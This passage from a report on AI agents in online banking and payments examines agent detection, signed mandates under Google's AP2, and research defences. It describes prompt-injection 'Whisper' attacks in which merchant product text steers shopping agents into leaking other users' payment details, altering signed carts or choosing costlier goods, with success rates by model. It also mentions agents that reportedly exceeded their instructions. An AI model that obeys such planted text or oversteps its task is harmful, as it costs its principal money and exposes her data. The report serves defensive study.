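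The comparison favours FP-Agent because it was trained on all seven agents, while the free Cloudflare controls rely heavily on lists of known bots. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) describes a newer Cloudflare system, Precursor, that analyses a visitor's interactions throughout a session. The result of one in seven may therefore be a poor guide to what Cloudflare's current paid products can do.

### Identity without intent

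In FP-Agent, the researchers gave every agent a harmless task. No page contained an attacker's instructions, and no agent worked for a thief. Wang and colleagues aimed to detect browsing agents "regardless of intent", and their classifier's possible outputs were the names of seven agents and "human". Its perfect score shows that it could separate these eight classes, but the study did not test whether it could tell a helpful Claude from a hijacked one.

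Other fingerprinting studies have the same scope. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, identified six agents, human visitors and conventional crawlers with 100% accuracy on their own site. They added evidence from the network connection, such as how the visitor's software sets up encryption and which headers it sends with a request. Gemini and Claude had almost identical network evidence but different mouse and keyboard behaviour. Network evidence is available before the visitor clicks anything, and the classifier had an F1 above 0.6 after three requests.

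*Known By Their Actions* (2026) describes a classifier that tells apart language models operating a browser through the same software, using only their actions on the page. If it works as described, a model's decisions leave a detectable pattern beyond the patterns the software produces. This is the most promising of these results for detecting a hijack, because an attacker's text also influences the model's decisions. But the experiment compared different models, while a hijack changes what the same model is trying to do.

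Knowing which agent is present still helps. A bank can apply its rules for agents, contact the right provider and notice when an agent appears on an account that has never had one. Canale and Soulis, writing about agents on company computers, argue that whether a tool is authorised depends on identity and policy, not on how it behaves. On that view, a fingerprint can help a bank enforce a rule such as "no outside agents", but not one such as "only what the customer wants".

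### What banks are buying

In the autumn of 2026, US banks found AI agents in customers' accounts and had to decide how to handle them. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*, drawing on reports by Reuters and Axios, says some customers had given AI assistants their banking passwords. Some of the agents reportedly attempted actions beyond their instructions, though there were no confirmed reports of customers losing money. Morgan Stanley began blocking outside agents but said it had seen no rogue ones on its systems.

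IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* reports that Charles Schwab was blocking attempts by major agents, including Meta's assistant Muse, only in the "tens and twenties" each week, though Schwab could count only the agents it recognised.

A bank that blocks every agent only needs to distinguish agents from people, which is what the experiments tested, but it turns away honest customers' agents along with the rest. A bank that admits agents must also judge their intent, which is harder. Biometric Update's *Socure launches Agent Intelligence to verify who’s behind AI agents* cites an executive who told Axios that the industry struggles to distinguish one agent from another, let alone an authorised agent from one that has gone rogue. Even so, several major US banks changed their account terms in November to treat an agent's actions, taken with the customer's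 permission, as authorised customer activity, according to Help Net Security's *Oscilar Agentic Intelligence brings AI agent detection to real-time risk decisions* (2026).

Three established fraud-detection companies announced products for this market at about the same time. BioCatch launched Agentic AI Risk Essentials (AiRE), Feedzai extended its Digital Trust product, and LexisNexis Risk Solutions added "Know Your Agent" intelligence checks. All three monitor both the login and the session that follows, and combine signs of automation with information about the device and the account.

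AiRE looks for unusual behaviour and for inputs generated by software, such as key presses or clicks. According to The Paypers, it also checks the browser's permissions, signs of the infrastructure agents run on and whether the agent identifies itself as one. BioCatch's wider system collects more than 3,000 data points, including keystrokes, mouse activity and touchscreen behaviour, as customers use their bank's website or app.

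Feedzai puts more emphasis on recognising the device over time. Its *Your Next Bank Customer Might Not Be Human* (2026) describes a device fingerprint that persists between visits, a risk score that uses intelligence shared across the company's network, and a cryptographic link between a session and a device the bank already knows. The company says the link lets a bank see whom an agent is acting for. The link would point to the same customer if the agent were hijacked, since the agent would still be on that customer's device.

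LexisNexis Risk Solutions (2026) compares agent activity with the identities, devices, networks and past behaviour it has recorded across its clients. The company says that detecting an agent does not establish whom the agent acts for, whether that person authorised the activity or whether the behaviour fits the authority given. It presents its network data as context for answering those questions.

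BioCatch makes the strongest claim about intent. It says its models use behaviour to assess what a user is trying to do and whether somebody is coercing or manipulating her. In a post on its website, BioCatch concedes that good and bad agents may look identical to a bank, but says that an agent paying a bill behaves differently from one "quietly mapping your controls". This is plausible when an attacker has to try many transfers to find the limit that triggers a review, because the trials leave a pattern. This difference in behaviour doesn't help a bank detect a hijacked agent that pays one bill to the wrong account.

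The companies' published figures don't show how well their detectors tell honest agents from hijacked ones. Feedzai reports that shared signals found 44% more fraud in the riskiest 0.1% of sessions, with no increase in false positives, according to The Paypers. That figure covers fraud of all kinds, so it doesn't measure how accurately the signals identify agents, let alone hijacked ones. In Biometric Update's *AI agent identity takes shape across fraud detection and access controls*, a LexisNexis executive says that an unnamed global financial institution used the company's detection to stop agents from carrying out sensitive transactions. The institution may simply have refused such transactions to every agent it found.

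A fourth vendor, Socure, does report an accuracy figure for agents, claiming 99.99% for identifying named consumer agents in its own laboratory, according to Help Net Security's *Socure links AI agents to verified people and businesses* (2026). The figure is consistent with FP-Agent and has the same limit, since it measures whether an agent can be identified, not whether it is helpful, malfunctioning or malicious.

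No public independent test of AiRE, Digital Trust or the LexisNexis checks appears to exist. Testing the claims about intent would require sessions in which the same agent, on the same kinds of device, sometimes did its job, sometimes made a mistake and sometimes followed an attacker's text. The test would also need to report how often each product interrupted harmless sessions, because harmful sessions are so rare that false alarms could far outnumber correct ones. Until someone runs such a test, the evidence supports buying these products to detect agents, but it is too weak to justify relying on them to judge what the agents are doing.

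### How much agent traffic there is

The vendors all describe rapid growth, usually without saying how many agents there are. LexisNexis says agent traffic rose by more than 750% in the first half of 2026, probably from a low starting level. It had earlier reported about 1,000 agentic commerce events in January 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2026), a tiny number for a company that monitors transactions worldwide.

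Socure says daily requests from AI agents rose by more than 1,700% in the year to September 2026, and that non-human traffic exceeded half of all internet traffic for the first time. Wang and colleagues, however, cite an estimate that bots had already reached 51% in 2024, so the two sources presumably count different things. Most non-human traffic comes from crawlers and other bots that never log in to a bank, so it is a poor guide to how many agents a bank will meet.

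Oscilar, which sells fraud detection to financial firms, identified 198,538 agent sessions on financial, payment and business software platforms between 1 September and 22 October 2026. About 13% reached a payment page and 7% reached a page for opening or applying for an account. Another 15% carried no identifying header or signature, so Oscilar found them only through device and network signals.

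That last figure seems to conflict with LexisNexis's statement that most personal agents do not declare themselves. This may be because Oscilar's percentage covers only the agents it detected, and agents that declare themselves are easier to detect. If half of all undeclared agents escaped detection, for example, their true share would be about 26% instead of 15%. The companies also have different clients and may define an agent differently.

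The same problem affects claims about what agents do. BioCatch says close to half of the agent interactions it detected took place at account opening, compared with Oscilar's 7%. Oscilar's total includes business software, where few visitors open bank accounts, so both figures may be right for their own clients. Judging an agent at account opening also differs from judging one in an existing customer's session, because the bank has no record of how a new applicant normally behaves.

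### When the driver changes, and when only the destination does

Control of a session can pass from a person to an agent, or from an agent to a person. Oscilar found such handoffs in about one in nine of the interactive agent sessions it classified, and in one in four of those that used a leading in-browser agent. Because of these handoffs, Socure gives a confidence score instead of a yes or no. A check at login would miss a later handoff.

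Suppose a customer logs in, looks at her balance and asks the agent in her browser to pay an electricity bill. Mouse paths disappear from the data the bank's script records, and text appears in whole blocks. These changes are good evidence that an agent has taken over but weak evidence of an attack, because honest customers often hand tasks to agents.

If hidden text in the bill tricks the agent into paying a thief, the agent pastes the thief's account number just as it would have pasted the electricity company's. It uses the same browser on the same computer, and its pointer jumps to the same "Pay" button, so the only difference the bank can see is the payee.

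The table shows what the bank should expect to see in these two cases and in a third, where a thief has copied the customer's session cookie. These expectations follow from how the software works, but neither Wang and colleagues nor Kang and colleagues tested them.

| Evidence | Customer hands over to an agent in her browser | Thief uses her cookie in his own browser | Attacker's text hijacks her agent |
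|---|---|---|---|
| Browser fingerprint | Usually stays the same | Usually changes, unless he imitates hers | Stays the same |
| Typing, scrolling and mouse | Change from human to automated | Often change | Mostly stay the same |
| Pages visited, payee and amount | May change, because the agent has a new job | Change to suit the thief | Change to suit the attacker |

A sudden change of browser fingerprint is therefore most useful for detecting the stolen cookie. BioCatch's *AI agent account takeover detection* explains that the patterns its method detects come from the software that executes the agent's actions, not from the instructions behind them. BioCatch presents this as an advantage, because an attacker can't change the fingerprint by giving an agent new instructions. But it also means that the fingerprint stays the same when an attacker hijacks an honest agent.

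The rule has exceptions. In FP-Agent, Claude for Chrome normally filled in fields without pressing keys, but switched to typing when instructed to in the forum task. An instruction hidden in a page could presumably have the same effect. Accuracy also fell sharply on unfamiliar tasks, which shows that the measured behaviour depends on the task. A detector might therefore pick up an agent's switch from comparing prices to filling in a form for a new payee, but it would pick up the same switch if the customer had asked the agent to do both.

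BioCatch also compares each session with the account's history. It treats a session that runs more independently than usual as a sign of an unauthorised agent. That would catch some intruders, but a customer who tries an agent for the first time produces the same change. Another sign is a series of visits that each reach further into risky functions. This could expose an attacker who explores an account over several sessions, or an agent that gradually exceeds its task, but a hijack that succeeds on the first payment leaves no such series.

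A bank may be able to identify a malicious operator who runs a hundred accounts by what those accounts share, even if every session looks ordinary. BioCatch distinguishes a consumer assistant that works for one account holder from a cloud tool that runs many sessions, and checks whether the device has been involved in fraud elsewhere. The bank has much less to compare when the operator uses a single account and a popular assistant.

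A bank can also weaken its protection by trusting an agent it recognises. Feedzai says its clients can trust an agent that returns with the same customer and avoid challenging it again, where their policies allow. This spares honest customers some interruptions, but an attacker who hijacks the agent after many harmless visits would also face fewer checks. The bank could skip the repeat challenge for logins and balance enquiries but still ask the customer to approve any payment to a new payee.

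## Signed agent identities and payment mandates

A bank can use mouse paths and browser properties to infer which agent is visiting, but it could be more certain if the agent's provider signed the agent's requests. A signature can also show that a principal approved a purchase. Web Bot Auth and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol use signatures to identify the agent, while Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed mandates to show what the agent may buy and how much it may pay.

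All three rely on pairs of keys. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes the matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that the private key produced a signature and that nobody has changed the signed text since.

### Signing the agent's requests

Web Bot Auth is a draft internet standard that lets websites verify who sent an automated request. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how automated visitors sign their requests. The company that runs the visitor publishes its public keys at a standard address, and a header in the request can give this address to the website. According to *web-bot-auth*, a technical explainer, the signature must also cover the website's domain, so a dishonest shop can't reuse a signed request at a bank.

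When an agent requests a shop's checkout page with a valid signature, the shop learns that someone holding the provider's private key signed a request to this shop. This is stronger evidence of identity than a browser fingerprint, because an impostor would need to steal the key.

*Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a "Signature Agent Card" in which a provider lists its agent's identity, purpose, expected rate of requests and keys. The provider writes the card, so the stated purpose is only as reliable as the provider. Even an accurate card describes the product in general, so the shop can't learn from it what one customer's agent is doing today.

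Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, applies the same signing method to shopping. The signature shows whether the agent is browsing or paying, and the agent can also send signed details about the customer and payment method. A shop can check the signature to confirm that it is dealing with an agent Visa recognises.

These signatures stay valid when an attacker hijacks the agent, because the provider's software signs whatever requests the model generates. A malicious operator who uses a popular assistant also gets that assistant's signature. Signing is voluntary and many honest agents don't do it, so a missing signature isn't a sign of malice.

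### Roles and mandates in AP2

Google announced AP2 in September 2025, and version 0.2 appeared in April 2026. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of the protocol, describes two main additions in that version. One lets an agent buy things while the principal is away, and the other defends against replay, the reuse of a valid authorisation. According to AP2's website, work on the specification will continue in the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys.

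The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides a purchase among five roles.

| Role | What it does |
|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds products, fills the cart, drafts the mandates and makes the purchase |
| Trusted surface | Shows the principal what she is approving and obtains her consent |
| Merchant | Signs the final cart and checks that the agent may buy it |
| Credential provider, such as a digital wallet | Checks that the agent may pay, then releases a payment token |
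| Merchant's payment processor | Checks that the token belongs to this cart and processes the payment |

One company may play several of these roles. A language model may handle communication for any role except the trusted surface, which must run on conventional, deterministic code. Every mandate check must also run on such code, so that an attacker can't use persuasive text to get a bad signature accepted.

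AP2 has two kinds of mandate. The Checkout Mandate proves to the merchant that the agent may buy particular goods. The Payment Mandate proves to the credential provider, the payment network and the processor that the agent may pay for them. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, which explains how to use AP2 with the Universal Commerce Protocol for online shopping, describes the Checkout Mandate as protecting the business and the Payment Mandate as protecting the funds. Separating them also protects the principal's privacy, since the payment companies don't normally need to see her basket.

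Each mandate is either open, setting limits before a cart exists, or closed, covering one final cart and its payment. If the principal is present, she sees the final cart and approves the closed mandates herself. If she plans to be away, she approves open mandates in advance, and the agent signs the closed ones with its own key. The open mandates specify the agent's public key, so a thief who copies them can't use them without the agent's private key.

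AP2 allows the agent's provider to sign the principal's approval on her behalf, after obtaining her consent on a trusted surface that the provider controls. The merchant and the payment companies then have to trust that the provider asked her, and the provider must keep the signing key out of the agent's reach.

### One purchase under a 200-dollar limit

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample data for a pair of women's size 9 gold trainers. Suppose a principal asks her agent to buy them for no more than $200 and then leaves.

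Before she goes, the agent drafts two open mandates. The Checkout Mandate permits one pair of these trainers from a shop called Demo Merchant. The Payment Mandate permits a payment of up to 20,000 cents to the same shop, and only for a purchase under that Checkout Mandate. Both expire after an hour. The trusted surface shows her the limits, and she approves them with a fingerprint or another login method.

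The agent then fills a cart, and the shop signs a checkout document listing one pair of trainers for $199. The agent's software computes

h = SHA-256(signed checkout)

where SHA-256 is a hash function, which turns any text into a short string that changes unpredictably if the text changes. It puts h in both closed mandates and signs them. In the sample, the string beginning "NivWhuqf" appears in the Checkout Mandate as the checkout hash and in the Payment Mandate as the transaction ID. If the shop raised the price to $209, its new document would have a different hash and neither mandate would match it. The hash does for the whole cart what dynamic linking does for a payee and an amount.

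The credential provider receives the open and closed Payment Mandates. It checks the signatures, confirms that $199 is within the limit and that the payee is allowed, and releases a payment token. The agent gives the token to the shop along with the Checkout Mandates. The shop checks the goods against the principal's limits and starts the payment. The processor confirms that the token belongs to this cart. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

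The sample shows only this successful purchase. The table applies AP2's rules to it and to six other attempts.

| What the agent tries | Result |
|---|---|
| Buy the trainers for $199 | Accepted |
| Buy the same trainers for $219 | The credential provider refuses, because 21,900 cents is over the limit |
| Buy a $199 gift card from the same shop | The shop refuses, because the card isn't an approved item |
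| Buy the trainers for $199 from another shop | The credential provider refuses the payee |
| Use the payment approval for a different cart | The processor refuses, because the hashes differ |
| Buy the trainers for $199 and send them to a stranger | Accepted |
| Buy size 9 for $199, having misheard "size 8" before drafting the mandates | Accepted, if the principal approved the limits without noticing |

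For the $219 attempt, the credential provider returns a signed receipt with an error and releases no token, so the shop doesn't get paid. If a shop or credential provider can't tell whether a purchase meets the limits, it can also return an error that brings the principal back to approve the final cart.

The delivery to a stranger succeeds because AP2's standard checkout limits cover the shop and the items but not the address. A company could add an address limit, since AP2 lets implementers define new kinds of limit. Any party that doesn't recognise a limit has to refuse the purchase, so one that hasn't adopted the address limit would block the purchase rather than ignore the limit. If the principal were present, she might notice a strange address in the final cart.

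AP2 can stop a gift card order that dynamic linking would let through, but it relies on the shop to check the items. The credential provider usually sees only the payee, the amount and the hash, so a dishonest shop could accept a different cart from a hijacked agent and still collect the money. Somebody would have to compare the two Checkout Mandates later to discover this.

### How an attack can produce valid mandates

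Aviv and colleagues looked for weaknesses across the whole process, including the steps before anyone signs. They considered five ways in which companies might deploy AP2:

- a single shopping agent that deals with a single merchant agent
- the same two agents, each with its own separate server of software tools
- a team of cooperating agents on each side
- a marketplace that deals with the shopping agent on behalf of less visible sellers
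- a shopping agent and a merchant agent that share a tool server

The catalogue contains 48 threats. Thirteen concern the software, directories and connections that the parties trust before mandate checks can protect a purchase. Ten change what a mandate means without forging it, and nine make a verifier attribute a signature or decision to the wrong party. Another nine exploit stale, altered or reused transaction data. The remaining seven damage the evidence people would need in a dispute.

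The researchers scored each threat by averaging two ratings from 0 to 10, one for conventional software severity and one for features that make agents riskier, such as autonomy. They multiplied the result by 0.97 because they had only demonstrated the attacks and not seen them in real deployments. An attacker who feeds misleading text to the agent before the mandates exist gets

(8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 = 7.2

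and a score from 7.0 to 8.9 counts as high. Eight of the 48 threats reached that band in at least one of the five deployments. Eight independent raters then scored 25 of the threats, and their ratings fell in the original band 111 times out of 120. This suggests that other people can apply the scoring method consistently. It says nothing about how often the attacks would succeed.

In one demonstration, a principal wants a camera for no more than $50. Her shopping agent is a team, one member of which compares draft mandates with her request. A new release changed that member's instructions so that it accepts a higher limit if circumstances seem to justify one. The merchant writes in its catalogue that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of authorisation. Its price-quoting tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and leaves out the payee, so the shopping agent drafts a Payment Mandate with an $80 limit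 and no restriction on who receives the money.

The checking agent raises no warning. The trusted surface shows the principal the $80 ceiling and the open choice of payee, described as headroom for the checkout, and she approves. The merchant then charges $80 for the same camera. All the signatures are valid, and the price is within the limit she signed.

The credential provider would see the same mandate if there had been no attacker and the agent had misread "50" as "80". It also can't rule out that she agreed to pay up to $80. The camera attack involves both malice and malfunction, because the merchant exploits a fault in the checking agent that its developers may have introduced by accident.

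Aviv and colleagues recommend that the trusted surface display the exact maximum, point out any missing payee restriction and reject a maximum above the principal's limit. This would stop the camera attack if the trusted surface knew her limit. But under AP2 the agent drafts the mandate, so the trusted surface would have to get the limit directly from her, perhaps by asking her to type it.

In another of their attacks, a malicious operator uses a stolen card. A Payment Mandate may include risk data, such as signs that a payment is or isn't suspicious. According to AP2's documentation, the trusted surface collects this data, but in the reference software the shopping agent fills in the field and no verifier checks where the values came from. A fraudster running his own agent can therefore enter a low risk score and claim that the cardholder has already passed an extra security check. The remedy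 is to accept risk data only if an authorised source has signed it.

Aviv and colleagues had no complete public AP2 deployment to test, so they built their own and gave it the weaknesses each attack required. The camera attack, for example, requires a loosened rule, a quote that names no payee and a principal who accepts the merchant's explanation. A careful company could prevent all of these weaknesses, but the study can't show how many companies would do so.

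Their main finding is that valid signatures alone don't show that a purchase reflects the principal's intent, and it doesn't depend on these details. The agent drafts a mandate before anyone signs it, partly from text supplied by merchants and tools. The Whisper attacks exploit this by steering AP2 shopping agents through product text.

### Using a valid mandate twice

A valid mandate can also cause harm when submitted more than once. An agent that gets no reply may try again, a faulty scheduler may send the same payment several times, or a thief may copy a mandate from a debugging log. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at eBay in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, before version 0.2 appeared. They found that a verifier checking only signatures and expiry dates will accept every copy until the mandate expires. Such a verifier may also accept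 a mandate at a merchant it wasn't meant for.

Their proposed remedy, the Zero-Trust Runtime Verifier (ZTRV), is a program that every payment request must pass through before it reaches the merchant or its payment provider. It computes a hash of the circumstances in which the agent is using the mandate,

H = SHA-256(task, agent, merchant, scope)

and compares it with a hash in the signed mandate. If someone redirects the mandate to a different merchant, the two don't match and the verifier refuses it.

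Each mandate also contains a single-use number. The verifier checks whether the number has been used and records it in one indivisible step, so two copies of a mandate that arrive at the same moment can't both be accepted. The verifier also rejects any mandate older than a fixed period, so it can safely delete a number once that period has passed since the mandate's first use. By then the mandate will have expired, because it was issued before it was used.

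In a simulation, ZTRV stopped all replayed and redirected mandates and blocked no legitimate ones, taking about 3.8 milliseconds per check at 10,000 transactions a second. The comparison system stopped none, which was inevitable because it had neither of the new checks. The experiment therefore shows that the method works and is fast enough to be practical, but not how well it would cope with attackers who knew about it and tried to get around it.

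Version 0.2 of AP2 closes part of the gap by tying each closed mandate to one cart, one open mandate and one agent's key. However, a hijacked agent can still sign several different closed mandates under the same open one. AP2's documentation requires the shopping agent to wait for a rejection before it signs another, while payment companies may refuse overlapping mandates but do not have to. Enforcement therefore depends partly on the agent, which may be the attacker. As one solution, the documentation suggests putting the agent's key behind conventional code that checks each mandate before signing.

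If that code failed and the payment companies accepted five overlapping purchases of the trainers, the agent could spend $995 under a $200 limit. Recording the single-use number of each closed mandate wouldn't prevent this, because each new one would have a new number. The payment companies would also need to track the open mandate.

Lan and colleagues put an attacker and a badly configured scheduler in the same threat category because both submit the same valid mandate again. The merchant can safely refuse the extra payment either way, but it would need the agent provider's records to find out what caused the replay.

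### Evidence for a later dispute

Mandates can help settle disputes after a purchase. An investigator can collect the Checkout Mandate, the Payment Mandate and their receipts, recompute the hashes, and establish which cart the parties accepted and which limits the principal approved. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, introduced in March 2026, similarly links the customer's identity, her instructions to the agent and the resulting transaction in a signed record that the parties can consult later.

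Records like these can resolve some disputes. If an agent spent $219 under a $200 limit, the mandates show that somebody failed to enforce the limit. If a customer approved a cart and later claims she never saw it, her signature is good evidence against her. But the same evidence could count unfairly against the principal in the camera example, who approved an $80 limit after the merchant misled her and her agent.

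The records also contain only what the parties signed, so they leave out the product page with the hidden instruction and the model's reasoning when it chose the wrong size. An investigator who finds a valid $199 purchase within a $200 limit can't tell from the mandates whether the agent was hijacked or confused, or whether the principal regrets buying the trainers. She would need the provider's execution log to find out.

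Even the signed evidence may be hard to obtain. AP2's specification leaves the rules for storing and retrieving it to others. Aviv and colleagues warn that companies may have to delete the evidence under data-deletion laws. They also warn that a marketplace's signature may hide which seller set the terms.

### Limiting the loss without finding the cause

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection, and it requires implementers to treat every agent as a potential attacker. The documentation accepts that an injected instruction may lead an agent to choose a bad product, and relies on the limits in the mandates to cap the damage. It doesn't claim that mandates can tell an honest agent from a hijacked one.

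This is a reasonable answer to a problem that detectors haven't solved. A hijacked agent might be able to spend everything the account allows under session-level trust, but under the open mandates for the trainers it can spend at most $200 at one shop within an hour, provided the payment companies also prevent overlapping purchases. A thief who has only copied the session cookie can't spend even that, because he has neither the agent's key nor a way to approve a new mandate.

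The cap can also cover a series of payments. Suppose the principal permits 12 monthly payments of up to $100 each, with a total budget of $1,000. The most she can lose is

min(12 × $100, $1,000) = $1,000

whether the agent is faulty, hijacked or working for a thief. She doesn't need to know which to decide if she can accept that risk.

However, the cap protects a principal only if the limit is set well. It offered little protection in the camera example because the attacker influenced the limit. Small losses for each principal can also add up to a large gain for an attacker. For example, 10,000 hijacked agents with $200 limits could spend $2 million. The agents' provider would then need to find the cause quickly, since every new mandate would expose another customer to the same attack.

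The table shows what each signature, check or record establishes about a purchase and which of the three conditions (working as intended, malfunctioning or malicious) remain possible.

| Artefact | What it proves if valid | Conditions it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth signature | Someone with the provider's key signed a request to this website | All three |
| Trusted Agent Protocol signature | An agent that Visa recognises is browsing or paying at this shop | All three |
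| Merchant's signature on the cart | The shop offered these goods at this price | All three |
| Closed mandates that the principal approved | She, or a provider vouching for her, approved this cart and payment | All three, but a mistake or hijack has to get past her review |
| Open mandates plus closed mandates that the agent signed | The purchase fell within the approved limits | All three, with a cap on the loss |
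| ZTRV check | Nobody has recently used this mandate, and it is at the right merchant | All three; a failed check may mean a faulty retry or a theft |
| AP2 receipts or a Verifiable Intent record | What the principal authorised and what the parties accepted | All three if the purchase was within the limits; malfunction and malice if it wasn't |

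## Merchants and partner agents that steer an honest agent

In a Whisper attack, a dishonest merchant uses its product descriptions to hijack an honest principal's shopping agent.

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, measured how often such steering works against a sample shopping agent that Google publishes with AP2. They also designed a defence, which blocks carts that differ from the shop's listing and false requests for payment details. When the merchant merely persuades the agent to choose a more expensive product, the defence can only ask the principal whether she wants it.

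### What a product description can change

The researchers ran version 0.2 of the AP2 software unmodified, with 51 fictional users and a dishonest merchant that had joined the marketplace in the normal way. The merchant could write anything in its product text but could not control the user's request, the wallet or the model. The researchers tested three attacks, which they call Whispers.

Vault Whisper makes the agent fetch another user's payment details. In the sample software, the agent gives the wallet an email address to look up payment methods, and the merchant's text leads it to give someone else's. The wallet returns a label for that person's card, such as the brand and last four digits, which the merchant may then be able to read. AP2's mandates can't prevent this because the lookup happens before there is a cart to sign.

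In Branded Whisper, the merchant's text corrupts the cart. It may lead the agent to promote the merchant's product, demote a competitor's, add an item nobody requested, raise a price or send the payment to a different merchant. The cart still has a valid signature, but it no longer matches the listing or the request.

In Selection Whisper, the merchant makes a factual claim instead of giving the agent an instruction. For example, it may say that it has discontinued the cheaper of two suitable products and replaced it with a more expensive one. The agent therefore recommends the more expensive one. The resulting cart contains a real product at its listed price.

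| Attack | What it changes | Model | Trials | Success rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vault Whisper | The payment details the agent requests | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 90% (78.6–95.7%) |
| Branded Whisper | The contents of the signed cart | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 56% (42.3–68.8%) |
| Selection Whisper | The product the agent recommends | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90 | 73.3% (63.4–81.4%) |

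AP2's sample agents use Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by default. Selection Whisper succeeded 23.3% of the time on that model and more often on its successor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so the upgrade made the agent easier to mislead.

The researchers rewrote the Vault Whisper and Branded Whisper attacks over three rounds against the same model. Vault Whisper's success rate rose from 32% to 60% and then 90%, and Branded Whisper's from 14% to 34% and then 56%. The final rates therefore apply to a merchant who has practised against the model, which a real merchant could do because the sample software is public.

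No human shoppers took part. The sample agent is meant for a principal who is present and confirms the cart before paying, so some of these attacks might fail at that point. The rates measure how often the merchant's text changed the agent's behaviour, not how often a customer would have lost money.

The names Vault and Branded Whisper come from an earlier study, *Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta, 2026). The researchers asked an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash to find basketball shoes for outdoor use, and ran this task ten times in each condition. A merchant's hidden instruction put its product first in all ten trials, while no irrelevant product came first in the ten trials without it. The agent exposed another user's data in two of ten trials, which is compatible with a true rate between about 6% and 51%. The researchers did not test a defence.

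In one version of Vault Whisper, the attacker was a malicious operator, the person using the agent. In the version by Louck and colleagues, a dishonest merchant carried out the same attack while an honest person used the agent. The wallet could receive the same request in both cases, so closing the account might punish a victim.

### How much the choice of model matters

Louck and colleagues tried Selection Whisper on 17 Google models, and it succeeded between 23.3% and 73.3% of the time. It succeeded 41.1% of the time (31.5–51.4%) on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but only 1.2% (0.2–6.5%) on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Claude Opus 5 declined to recommend the unfamiliar premium brand, checked availability with the merchant or suggested another product. Checking with the merchant is sensible but offers weak protection, because a merchant that lied in its listing can also lie in its reply.

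Larger models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro at first appeared to resist every attempt, but only because the test cut off its replies before they named a product. When the researchers allowed longer replies, 61.9% of attempts succeeded.

They argue that a buyer can't get a resistant model just by choosing a particular vendor or paying more. Their evidence about vendors is fairly good. In a separate test of Vault Whisper, with 20 trials per model, Google's Gemma 4 leaked payment details in 5% of trials and its Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 95%. Their evidence about price is weaker, because the two equally priced models they compare leaked in 95% and 85% of trials, both high rates. In any case, AP2's maintainers don't choose which model each company uses.

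Models seem to resist instructions better than false facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed an instruction to promote a product in 7 of 90 scenarios, but accepted a factual claim with the same purpose in 9 of 32. The comparison is rough because the scenarios differed. A plausible explanation is that developers can train a model to distrust commands in a web page, but a shopping agent can't work without believing much of what a shop publishes about its products.

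The attack also worked on Google's consumer assistant. When the researchers pasted the merchant's claim into the chat, the assistant recommended the cheaper item in all eight trials. When it read the same claim on a web page, it recommended the more expensive item in all 12 trials, compared with none of 12 when the page lacked the claim. The samples are small, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance. The assistant's protection apparently covers text the user enters but not text the assistant retrieves, which would include a merchant's.

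A more expensive version of the assistant acted on the claim in 11 of 13 trials. In one of the two refusals, it correctly identified the page as a prompt injection test, so it was able to recognise the attack but usually didn't.

A bank that knew which model was visiting could use these results to estimate how easily a merchant might mislead the agent.

### Blocking a false lookup or an altered cart

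The researchers' defence, AP2 Verified-Intent Protection (A-VIP), treats the principal's signed request as limited permission and checks whether each step towards payment stays within it. This mostly avoids the need to judge whether a merchant's text is honest.

To stop Vault Whisper, A-VIP changes how the agent obtains payment details:

1. The agent sends the wallet its session number, a hash of the cart and the merchant's identity. There is no field for an email address.
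2. The wallet looks up who logged in to that session and returns a single-use token.
3. The agent passes the token to the merchant.
4. The merchant presents the token with the signed cart. The wallet checks that the token is unused and in date, that this is the right merchant and that the cart matches the hash. It then releases the payment method.

A merchant may still persuade the agent to ask about another user, but the agent has no way to express the request. The token is close to the capability Hardy wanted for his compiler, since it both identifies the payment method and gives permission to use it.

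The researchers acknowledge that a wallet could prevent the leak more simply by refusing to look up any account other than the one logged in. Their token also prevents a merchant from reusing the permission for another cart. They checked the design with a program that explored every possible state of a small model with three users, two sessions and three merchants. This is good evidence that the design is sound, but a company could still build it incorrectly. Both wallets and merchants' payment processors would have to change their software to use the token.

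Google accepted the leak as a moderate-severity bug and assigned an engineer to it. The attack still worked on the current sample software when the researchers wrote their paper.

To stop Branded Whisper, A-VIP keeps a copy of what the shop displayed. When the agent shows the principal a listing, the software records each product, price and currency. It later accepts a signed cart only if every line matches a recorded product and price, the quantity is within the request, and the total T is the sum of the lines:

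T = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + …

where q is the quantity of each item and p its price. The merchant receiving the money must also be the one that displayed the product. Together with checks against reused or duplicate mandates, these rules rejected all seven kinds of altered cart in the tests.

Ordinary code can detect both attacks by checking for a mismatch. In Vault Whisper, the account in the lookup differs from the account in the session, and in Branded Whisper, the cart differs from the listing. The researchers report no false positives, because honest purchases don't produce these mismatches.

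That claim rests more on logic than on experience with real shops. They report zero rejections only for 68 carts from successful Selection Whisper attacks, all of which matched their listings. Zero rejections in 68 is compatible with a true rejection rate of up to 5.3%. An honest shop that raised a price between listing and checkout would also fail the check until it displayed the new price. Tax and delivery charges pass only if the shop displayed them as separate lines or the request authorised them.

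The copy of the listing also has to be accurate, and the researchers assume that an honest agent records it. If a language model made the copy, a merchant might be able to corrupt it as well as the cart, so a company would be wise to use conventional code instead.

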